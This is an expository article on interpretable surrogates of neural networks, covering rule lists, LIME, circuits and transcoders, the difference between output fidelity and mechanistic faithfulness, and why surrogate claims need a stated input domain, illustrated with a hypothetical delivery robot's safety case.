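# Interpretable surrogates of neural networks: declaring where they hold or claiming they match everywhere

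## What a surrogate is, and two ways to state what it explains

A surrogate is a simple model that people study in place of a trained neural network, which is called the surrogate's source network. A neural network computes its output from its input using numerical weights, often millions or billions of them, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on example data. Reading the weights gives little idea of what the network will do with a new input. A person can, however, follow a short list of if-then rules on paper from input to output. If the list behaves as the network does, the person can learn about the network by reading the list.

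Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that a user can then reason with the surrogate directly instead of querying the network. Their general method is to choose, from a family of readable models, the surrogate g that minimizes L(g, f) + λR(g). Here f is the source network, L measures how far g disagrees with it, R measures how complex g is, and λ sets how much disagreement the maker will accept for a simpler model. Because this trades agreement for simplicity, a surrogate usually matches its network on some inputs but not others. Its makers can specify the inputs on which they say it matches, or claim that it matches everywhere, either outright or by naming no limits.

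### Four kinds of surrogate

Rule lists and decision trees trained to copy a network go back at least to the 1990s. In a rule list, the first rule that applies to an input gives the answer. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, with an answer at the end of each branch. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, which builds a tree by querying the network. Ordinary tree-building methods have few training examples left near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN generates new inputs and has the network label them, so it can choose each test using at least 1,000 examples. *ReasonX* (2026) shows a simpler method in a few lines of code, which train a network, collect its predictions, and fit a small tree to those predictions instead of the true labels, so the tree also copies the network's mistakes.

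A local linear fit covers the neighbourhood of a single input. The best-known method is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). To explain how a network classified one document, LIME makes many copies of it with random words missing and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum over a handful of words to the network's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The result is a short list of words that made the classification more or less likely. Ribeiro and colleagues state that a good fit near one input does not imply a good fit elsewhere.

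A circuit is a part of the source network that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for one in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They studied sentences that name two people, say Mary and John, and stop after words like "John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one word position to another, and the circuit contains 26 of them. To run a circuit, researchers must also decide what to do with the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues replaced each excluded head's output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar.

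Replacement models are copies of a language model in which researchers have swapped some components for more readable ones. The usual part to swap is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that occurs in every layer and processes each word position separately. Its neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained substitutes called transcoders. A transcoder has far more units than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. For an MLP input x it computes

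z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), and then TC(x) = W₂z + b₂,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂. The training penalises two quantities, the squared distance between TC(x) and the true MLP output, and the total activity in z. The second penalty keeps most units silent, and the active ones, which researchers call features, often have a recognisable meaning. One feature in GPT-2 small responds mainly to Polish surnames.

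Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. They replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model with these transcoders. The replacement model's most likely next word matched the original's on 50 percent of a varied set of prompts, restricted to those that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. They also built a local version for one prompt at a time, which copies the original's attention patterns and adds back the transcoders' errors, so it matches the original exactly on that prompt by construction. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), one replacement model agreed with its source network on 98.7 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words), on prompts written for a study of how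 AI agents use memory. The two studies used different models, transcoders and prompts, so the gap has more than one possible cause, and neither percentage means much unless the reader knows which prompts produced it.

### Fidelity, accuracy and mechanistic faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the source network's outputs on stated inputs. Accuracy is how often a model gives the right answer to the task. Craven and Shavlik measured both on test examples kept out of training. On heart-disease records, the network was right 84.5 percent of the time and the surrogate tree 81.8 percent, and the two agreed on 94.1 percent of cases. On a DNA task, the tree was right on 87.6 percent of cases but agreed with the network on only 85.7 percent, so on at least about 2 percent of cases the tree was right where the network was wrong. Those cases make the tree a better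 predictor, but they are errors if the tree is meant to show what the network does.

High fidelity does not guarantee accuracy either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and a linear model trained directly on those costs scored 0.78. This is one network on one dataset, and the size of the gap may be particular to it, but it shows that a surrogate can match a network closely and still lose the network's accuracy advantage over a plain linear model.

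Fidelity also depends on which outputs one compares. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built replacement models from a small selection of the original neurons with a light correction. These models matched the source network's next-word probabilities more closely than transcoder-based models did, but were clearly worse at reconstructing its MLP outputs.

Mechanistic faithfulness is a stronger property that requires the surrogate to reach its outputs by the same internal steps as the source network. Olah (2025) illustrates the distinction in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by quite different procedures. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a small network whose mechanism is known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network takes four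 binary inputs. It first checks whether the first two differ and whether the last two differ, then checks whether both results are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs perfectly, but it used a lookup table in the first layer and had no active features in the second. Anyone who read it as a description of the network would wrongly conclude that the second step does not exist.

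Comparing outputs could not have exposed this, since there were no further inputs to try. Researchers have to intervene on both models, changing something inside the surrogate and making the corresponding change in the network, and then compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this for their local replacement models, which match the original exactly when nobody disturbs them. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude that an explanation found in a replacement model primarily explains the replacement.

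Some researchers now test for the three properties separately. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) accepts a simple rule as a surrogate only if it tracks the network's graded outputs, comes within three percentage points of the network's accuracy, agrees with the network case by case more often than chance would produce, and passes an intervention test. The case-by-case test is meant to catch a rule that is about as accurate as the network but succeeds on different examples.

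Papers on surrogates and circuits define "faithful" differently. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, while Vidal and Ferry call a surrogate faithful if its outputs equal the original's throughout the domain of interest. Neither definition requires the circuit or surrogate to follow the same internal steps as the original model.

### Stating the claim

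Suppose that f(x) is the source network's output on input x, that g(x) is the surrogate's, and that both are numbers. Let d be the largest difference that the makers of the surrogate regard as harmless. They can then make an all-input claim:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ d for every possible x.

Or they can make a scoped claim, which names a set of inputs D, the declared domain:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ d for every x in D.

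A scoped claim can also name a probability distribution P, that is, a set of inputs together with how often each occurs:

if x is drawn from P, then |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ d with probability at least 1 − e.

An unqualified claim has the form "g matches f to within d", without specifying D or P. Readers have no reason to exclude any input, so they read it as a claim about all inputs, even if the only evidence is a test on a few hundred examples.

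Omitting the scope can make a true claim false. For example, suppose f(x) = |x| and g(x) = x. The two functions are identical on the interval from 0 to 1, so the scoped claim holds there with d = 0. At x = −1, f gives 1 and g gives −1, a difference of 2. The difference keeps growing as x decreases, so if x can be any number, no d makes the all-input claim true. Someone who tested g only on numbers between 0 and 1 would find perfect agreement, however many they tried.

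The distribution matters in the same way, even when the functions and the tolerance stay fixed. With d = 0.2 and x uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, f and g agree to within d with probability 1. If x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, they agree to within d only when x is at least −0.1, which has probability 0.55.

A single counterexample inside D refutes a scoped claim about every x in D. The probabilistic form allows a share e of misses, and those misses could all fall in one kind of situation, possibly the one that matters most.

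Published work contains claims of both forms. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) define an "input-robust" circuit as one whose output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's for every input in a set Z, for example all points within a small distance of some chosen images. They cover whole regions because a circuit can match the network at each chosen image and stop matching after a tiny change to the image. Wang and colleagues instead used a distribution of sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

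Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe a three-way trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, meaning the region where it is supposed to hold. Shrinking the region lets a simpler model fit better, but a surrogate that holds almost nowhere is of little use. In one experiment, they fitted linear models over regions of different sizes to explain the same prediction of the same network. One input feature counted in favour of the predicted class with the largest region but against it with smaller ones, so a reader needs to know the region to interpret the explanation.

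### A delivery robot and its safety case

Suppose a delivery robot carries a network that reads its sensor values and chooses "move" or "brake". Engineers have trained a surrogate, a list of twelve rules, to copy the network. The declared domain is dry pavement, daylight and speeds up to 2 metres per second. If "brake" counts as 1 and "move" as 0, a tolerance of d = 0 means that the list and the network make the same decision. The scoped claim is that they do so on every input the robot can meet under those conditions. The unqualified claim would be "these twelve rules explain the braking network", and somebody planning deliveries on a wet evening could fairly assume that it applies. The scoped claim does not cover wet evenings. The network may brake well in the rain, but the list is no evidence that it does.

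A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For the robot, part of the argument would be that it brakes whenever a person is in its path. A safety engineer who has only the network can run tests, but cannot tell from the weights how it behaves on untested inputs. With the rule list, the engineer can check the twelve rules by hand for a combination of sensor values that lets the robot move towards a person and, if there is none, show a reviewer why. If the list brakes on every input in D where a person is in the robot's path, and the network agrees with the list on every input in D, then the network brakes on those inputs too. The engineer establishes the first premise by reading the rules. The second is the scoped claim, and without it the engineer has shown only that the list is safe. Agreement alone doesn't show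 that the network is safe, because the list could faithfully copy a dangerous network, though the engineer could then see the danger by reading the list.

A surrogate would rarely be enough for a safety case on its own. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) is a survey written largely by engineers from the German car industry and its research partners. They expect that safety arguments for complex systems built on neural networks will in many cases combine several safety mechanisms. They also say the arguments must include an analysis of how a network behaves on data containing concepts absent from its training, because the world it operates in keeps changing.

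## How surrogates that pass their tests come apart from the network on other inputs

The safety argument for the delivery robot depends on the braking network agreeing with its rule list on every input in the declared domain. Evidence for such agreement usually comes from tests on inputs much like those used to build the surrogate. In the experiments below, surrogates pass such tests but then give different outputs from their networks on other inputs, or give the same outputs by different internal steps. Most of the experiments use small networks, where researchers can control the training data exactly or know the mechanism in advance, so they are better evidence that these failures can happen than of how often they happen in large models.

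### Simplified attention on unfamiliar brackets and code

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early and clear demonstration in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of balanced brackets such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

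The training set had 200,000 strings, and each test set had 20,000. Strings in the first test set repeated a pattern of opening and closing brackets from training, but with different bracket types. Two more sets, one of short strings and one of long, used new patterns. The last set had deeper nesting. The networks were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones and right about 75 percent of the time on deeper nesting.

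Each network had two layers, with one attention head per layer. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every earlier position. The positions whose keys best match the query get most of the attention. The first layer seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the unmatched bracket.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways. For the first two, they collected its keys and queries on 1,000 training strings. In the first, they used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these vectors varied most, and discarded everything outside the first few. In the second, they sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. The third, which they call one-hot attention, used no data and gave all the attention to the single best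 match.

The simplified model with only four dimensions left made the same prediction as the network nearly 100 percent of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the network was still almost perfect, but the simplified model diverged from it considerably. Clustering gave a similar result. Anyone relying on these surrogates would have underestimated how well the network generalises. The surrogate with one-hot attention matched the network on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so a reviewer relying on it would have overestimated the network's accuracy there.

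A second experiment used larger models trained to predict the next character in Java functions. The researchers simplified one attention head at a time and tested the result on Java and on three languages absent from training (JavaScript, PHP and Go). Among characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified model agreed with it consistently less often in the unfamiliar languages than in Java. The drop was largest where the model had to close a bracket or repeat a name from earlier in the function. Cutting one head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 percent in Java and to as low as 61 percent in the other languages. This head appears to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it.

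This gap did not appear on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other clues in the context help predict the bracket, so damage to one head matters less. They simplified only one component at a time, and they suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would produce larger gaps.

### What a fit to familiar data leaves out

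The bracket experiment suggests that a simplification can fail on new inputs because it discards information that varied little in the original data but decides the answer elsewhere. Singular value decomposition keeps the directions that vary most in the data it is given. In the bracket network, these carried coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which was enough for familiar strings. An eight-dimensional version reproduced many of the network's mistakes at shallow depths but did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the network often succeeded. Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the simplification to more varied data would reduce some of the mismatches with the network, though it could still lose weakly represented features.

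*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) develops a geometric version of this explanation for transcoders and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer passes on, using a few readable features. Both methods rebuild a vector of activations h as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per feature. These directions form the dictionary, which training fits to familiar inputs.

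For any distribution of inputs, let M be the average of the matrix hhᵀ. The r leading eigenvectors of M are the directions that carry most of the activity, and together they span the active subspace. Let Π_new be the projection onto the active subspace for new inputs, and Π_dict the projection onto the r main directions of the dictionary. Lim and colleagues define the faithfulness gap as

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖,

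where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the dictionary exactly covers the old active subspace, then

Δ ≤ (2/γ) ‖M_new − M_old‖,

where γ is the difference between the r-th and the next eigenvalue of M_old. A small change in the activations can therefore open only a small gap, provided that the active directions stand out clearly from the rest. They also prove that the avoidable part of the loss from projecting new activations onto the dictionary's subspace lies between two fixed multiples of Δ².

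In the simplest case, r = 1, the old activations all lie along one line, which the dictionary covers, and the new ones lie along a line at an angle θ to it. The projection loses a fraction sin²θ of the new activations' squared length, which is 3 percent at 10 degrees and 25 percent at 30 degrees.

Their repair takes activations from the new inputs, rotates the dictionary onto the new active subspace and then refits it. The same input still activates the same features with the same strengths. In tests on several language models, the repair did at least as well as fully retraining on the new data, judged by how removing features affected the model's output. But the guarantees cover only the projection loss, and Lim and colleagues point out that a feature's meaning may change when its direction does. The method also needs a sample of the new inputs, so it helps only someone who has noticed that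 the inputs have changed.

Changing the inputs does not always reduce a surrogate's fidelity. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices, using only the middle 80 percent of the income distribution, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 in this range. It fell to 0.289 for the 10 percent of homes with the lowest incomes but stayed at about 0.65 for the 10 percent with the highest. Part of the fall could come from how R² is calculated. It depends on the squared disagreement divided by the variance of the network's outputs, so the same absolute disagreement gives a lower score where those outputs vary less.

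In the high-income range, the network's typical error against true prices was 0.927, up from 0.519 in the middle range. The surrogate's error there was 0.841, so it now predicted prices better than the network did, although it tracked the network no better than before. A reader who saw only the fidelity score would not have known that the network was much less accurate there.

### Features and shortcuts that the network does not have

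A surrogate can also contain machinery that is absent from its source network. Olah shows how this happens with a function simple enough to check by hand. The source network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one, using two units per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

Each input number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data recovers almost exactly these units. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), appear in 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder acquired a new feature that responds to p and outputs p:

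p · ReLU(λ p·x − b),

where λ and b are numbers that training sets. The source network treats p like any other input and has no such unit.

The feature appears because the training penalty is lower when fewer units are active. Reproducing p takes three ordinary units but only one special feature. This difference matters more when p occurs more often and when the penalty is heavier, and Olah found that the product of p's frequency and the penalty's weight controlled whether the feature formed. The ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they did not activate on p.

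The surrogate gives the correct output on p, but it now responds differently from the source network when the input changes. For example, if λ = 1 and b = 2, the special feature alone produces 1 in each of the first three places at p. If the first input number falls to 0.9, the source network returns 0.9, 1 and 1, but the special feature returns 0.9 in all three places because it depends only on the sum of the first three inputs.

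Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the absolute-value function it has entries only on the diagonal, since each output depends on one input, whereas the special feature fills in the entries between the first three numbers. Jacobian matching adds a term to the training penalty,

‖J_network − J_transcoder‖²,

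which grows as the two tables diverge. Computing the tables in full would be very expensive, so Olah multiplies both by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same quantity on average, up to a constant factor. With this term, the special feature disappeared, although some of the ordinary features remained slightly rotated.

Olah presents this as a preliminary result and names two difficulties. The transcoder can reduce the penalty in an unintended way by using features that have large weights but are barely active, which change its Jacobian with little effect on the rest of its training loss. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because large models probably store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons that it shares with other features. This sharing adds many small entries to the Jacobian that a readable surrogate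 does not need to reproduce.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applied this criterion to six transcoders for larger models, from Google's open Gemma 3 family. In late layers, the transcoders' Jacobians aligned less well with the original's than did those of replacement models built from a selection of the original neurons. The gap was 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. Nearly all of the transcoders' alignment came from features that correspond to single neurons. None of these transcoders was trained with a Jacobian term, so we can't tell from these results whether adding one works at that size.

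Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder must reproduce the output of its own layer, so it can depart from the network's mechanism by only one step at a time. Cross-layer transcoders lose much of this protection because a feature in an early layer can write directly to later ones. For the hand-set Boolean network described earlier, which computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), the transcoder's lookup table consisted of eight first-layer features. Four responded to the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and the other four each detected that one XOR was false. The network itself needs the second step that the table leaves out, and its answer fails if the connection between the layers is cut.

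The training penalty encourages this shortcut. The penalty on an active feature depends on the combined length of all the vectors it writes. A feature that writes with strength s to each of four layers has a combined length of 2s, because the squared lengths of vectors at right angles add, while four separate features would have lengths totaling 4s. Reusing an early feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty than representing an intermediate step.

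The same researchers looked for this pattern in real language models. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2, an earlier Google model, cross-layer features in the first two layers made nearly all the contributions to the predicted word, while with single-layer transcoders the contributions built up steadily from layer to layer.

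The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 completes the text of a standard software licence with the word "sell". The single-layer version contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" in the real licence and shifted it towards similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing", in an invented one. The cross-layer version had no matching features and made the completion look like pure memorisation. The effect of suppressing the features is evidence that general grammar plays some part. But the true mechanism is unknown, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer explanation could be right in this case and the single-layer one could contain spurious steps.

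### Many subcircuits with the same answers

Another problem is that several surrogates can pass the same test. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every subcircuit, meaning every choice of neurons and connections to keep. Several different subcircuits gave the right answer on all four standard inputs. Choosing the smallest did not narrow them to one, because some had the same number of connections arranged differently.

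The researchers then added random noise to the inputs and compared the raw scores behind each yes-or-no answer. One leading subcircuit matched the network's answers slightly more often than another, even though its raw scores seemed to follow the network's less closely. Scaling up the inputs, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), did not distinguish the two subcircuits either.

The original network was trained on noisy inputs. When the researchers trained another network almost without noise, the tests distinguished the subcircuits more sharply but ranked them inconsistently, with one doing better under noise and another on the scaled inputs. Some subcircuits computed XOR under noise more accurately than the network did. A likely reason is that training without noise constrains a network only at the four standard inputs, so what it and its subcircuits do elsewhere is largely accidental. Although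 this is a toy case, it is unusually favourable for finding the right circuit because the researchers could examine every candidate.

Rankings by faithfulness score are also unreliable for circuits in language models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equally large circuits for the same task. Each circuit's faithfulness score is based on how closely its output probabilities match the network's. The paper also measures each circuit's behaviour on held-out prompts, for most tasks by how often it gives the network's answer. When excluded components received activations from other prompts, the circuit with the better score behaved worse on held-out prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method that found the circuits. When they received average activations instead, the figure for one method rose from 24.4 to 46.2 percent, close to the 50 percent expected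 from random ranking.

### Circuits when the prompts change

Researchers usually find a circuit using one kind of prompt, then call it the circuit for the task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how well such circuits generalize to other prompts for the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the prompts' syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5 percent of the model's connections. They scored it on a scale where 1 means it matches the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

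Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants across three language models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two did, and in 7 neither did. Scores could drop sharply. In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and asks what one of the boxes contains. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for completing a repeated sequence worked on every variant they tried.

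Searching for a circuit with a mixture of prompts doesn't necessarily yield a single mechanism. A circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. When Rai and colleagues searched with an equal mixture of both tasks, they got one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all its connections were in at least one of the separate circuits, so it seems to combine two mechanisms. Broader test data can therefore make a circuit usable on more inputs without making it a better account of how the model works.

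In other experiments, circuits do keep working when the inputs change. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task in which the model should continue "A B C D ... A B C" with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and used a fifth, mixed set as a control. For each set, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models (open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), for a total of 75.

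In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared about 37 percent of their combined connections, and two from the same band shared about 39 percent, so most of the difference between bands was noise in the extraction. On average, a circuit was only two or three percentage points more accurate on its own band than on the others. Connections found in just one band improved performance on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as they did on their own band. In every model but the smallest, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

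A null result like this is informative only if the method could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. They kept the six models in which a separate test confirmed that the rules used different components. In those models, the components specific to one rule did not help with the other. In a smaller repetition of the main study, on choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, circuits also transferred well between bands.

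Even on the copying task, circuits transferred unevenly. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1 percent accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7 percent accurate on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained more of the connections needed for common words.

These results do not really conflict with those of Rai and colleagues. Replacing common words with rare ones does not change the copying procedure, but asking about the eighth object instead of the first may require the model to do something different. The two groups also used different search methods. Limiting a circuit to 5 percent of connections could exclude some that matter for a second variant, even if the mechanism is largely the same. A failed transfer is therefore strong evidence that the circuit is a poor surrogate for the new prompts,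 but weaker evidence that the model has a second mechanism.

In *Certified Circuits* (2026), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues report another kind of success, with image classifiers. They run a circuit-finding method 1,000 times, each time on a random part of the example images, and keep only the components that it selects almost every time. They prove that adding, removing or swapping a limited number of examples doesn't change the resulting circuit. With their usual settings for images, the limit is one. On a set of unusually hard photographs, these circuits were right 94 percent of the time and ordinary circuits 60 percent.

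The full network was right on only 7 percent of the same photographs. Given these two accuracies, the circuit and the network can have given the same answer on at most 13 percent of them. The circuit is therefore a poor surrogate for the network on these images, even if it is a useful classifier. Its accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because Anani and colleagues tested the circuit for each class only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 percent.

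An average over ordinary text can hide a loss on a particular task. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a new way of training sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 with the standard one. On 2,048 passages of web text, the new version disturbed the model's next-word probabilities 1 to 3 percent less. But on 2,048 Mary-and-John prompts, the model was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points less accurate with the new version than with the standard one, a small loss that the web-text results did not show.

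Scores for single prompts can mislead in the opposite direction. A common measure divides the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect and counts any departure from 1 as unfaithfulness. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that some of the most extreme scores are artefacts of this division. Suppose the model's effect is 0.1 on one prompt and 5.0 on another, and the circuit's effects are 0.3 and 4.8. The circuit is off by 0.2 both times, but scores as 200 percent unfaithful on the first prompt and 4 percent on the second. The paper's preferred measure adds up the effects over all prompts before dividing. Here that gives 5.1 divided by 5.1, a perfect score, because the two errors cancel. Reporting the difference between the two effects on each prompt would avoid both problems.

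Claims that two models share a circuit are fragile too. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict steps in simple proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from a model in which training had forced 75 percent of the weights to zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections. The overlap between the lists was 0.666, where 1 means identical lists. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program had broken these ties by head number. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits were unchanged.

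Other findings in the same study held up better. The same training conditions led to larger circuits under different extraction methods. In the model with mostly zero weights, Sheng and Fu removed the components that belonged to the circuits for multi-step proofs but not to those for the individual steps. Accuracy on multi-step proofs fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on single steps stayed above 99 percent. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report which circuit they extracted and by what rule, how they broke ties, and how much overlap would occur by chance.

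### Wrong outputs and wrong mechanisms

The surrogates in these experiments fail in two ways. Some give wrong outputs on inputs outside their test data, as the simplified attention heads, the linear model of house prices and the box-task circuits did. Anyone who can run both models can discover such a failure if they try the right inputs. Others give the right output by a different mechanism from the network's. The lookup table for the Boolean network is the clearest case, and Olah's special feature is another, as long as the input is exactly p.

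More output tests on the same inputs cannot detect the second kind, so researchers have to intervene inside the models. Šekrst and Geld describe a test in which researchers take a feature from the replacement model and manipulate it in the original. For example, if replacing a "Texas" feature with a "California" one changes the original model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, researchers have evidence about the original as well as the replacement.

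Either fault can occur with the invented delivery robot. Suppose one of its twelve rules is to brake when the distance sensor reports an object within 1.5 metres. On wet pavement, the network might brake at 3 metres while the rule list still outputs "move", and a test in the rain would reveal the error. Suppose instead that the network ignores the distance sensor and relies on a camera, and that on dry pavement in daylight the two always lead to the same decision. The list then matches the network throughout its declared domain, but an engineer who reads it will wrongly expect the robot to brake even when mud covers the camera.

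Researchers disagree about whether a wrong mechanism matters apart from cases like the muddy camera. When the Boolean result appeared, one critic argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested running the transcoder on inputs between the binary values. The experimenters had not done this, so they had not shown that the lookup table gives wrong outputs anywhere. They agreed that the test would be useful but argued that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs, since two different procedures can give the same output on every possible input.

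The critic's standard is enough for the robot's safety argument, which concerns only the network's outputs inside the declared domain. The stricter standard matters to someone who wants to modify the network, or to know whether a language model worked out an answer or recalled it. It also matters to anyone who hopes to rely on a surrogate beyond the inputs they tested, because a correct mechanism would be one of the few reasons to expect the surrogate to keep matching the network.

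## Writing down the domain of a surrogate

Unless researchers have shown that a surrogate shares its network's mechanism, users have reason to trust it only on inputs where there is evidence that it matches the network. Its makers therefore need to describe those inputs precisely enough for users to tell whether a new input is one of them.

### From the hazard to a membership test

Engineers start by identifying the harm that the surrogate should help prevent and the decision it will inform. For the invented delivery robot, the harm is hitting a person, and the decision is whether to approve daytime deliveries based on an argument that uses the twelve rules. The engineers can then work out which disagreements between the rules and the network matter most. If the rules output "brake" where the network outputs "move", the engineers will believe that the robot stops when it does not. The opposite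 disagreement makes the network look more dangerous than it is, which wastes time but hurts nobody.

Next, the engineers list the conditions in which the robot will work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) provides a useful checklist, which sorts the operating conditions of aircraft into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the surroundings, which for the robot could be light and pavement. Operational parameters describe what the machine is doing, which could be its speed and load. System health parameters describe which of its parts are working, which could be the state of each sensor. The last group is easy to forget, but without it the domain would include conditions in which the robot has mud on its camera.

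The engineers then choose a form for the domain and write a membership test, a procedure that determines whether an input is inside it. They should fix all of this before they see how often the list and the network agree. Suppose they compare the two on 10,000 recorded situations and find 40 disagreements, 30 of them among the 500 situations with low sun. Excluding low sun from the domain would raise agreement from 99.6 to 99.9 percent without any change to the list. The exclusion may be sensible, but anyone who searches through enough conditions will find one that contains many of the disagreements by chance. The engineers therefore need new recordings to test the smaller domain.

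### A single input

The smallest domain is a single input. Ameisen and colleagues build each of their local replacement models for one prompt. The local model copies the original network's attention patterns on that prompt and holds fixed the factors by which the network rescales its activations. It also includes the transcoders' errors on the prompt as constants called error terms, one for every layer and word position.

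Suppose a true output is 5.0 and the transcoders give 4.2. The error term is 0.8, so the local model gives exactly 5.0. If a researcher changes something earlier in both models, the true output might become 7.0 and the transcoders' output 5.5. The error term stays at 0.8, so the local model gives 6.3 rather than 7.0. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

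The match on the prompt is exact by construction, so it is not evidence that the readable features explain anything. A better guide is the replacement score, the share of the influence from the prompt to the predicted word that never passes through an error term. On one prompt, the score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with single-layer ones. In a harder case, the model refused a request for malicious software that was disguised with misspellings and erratic capitals. Almost everything active at the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

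Fixing the attention patterns hides how the original model computed them. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the local model shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not why the original model attended to that mention.

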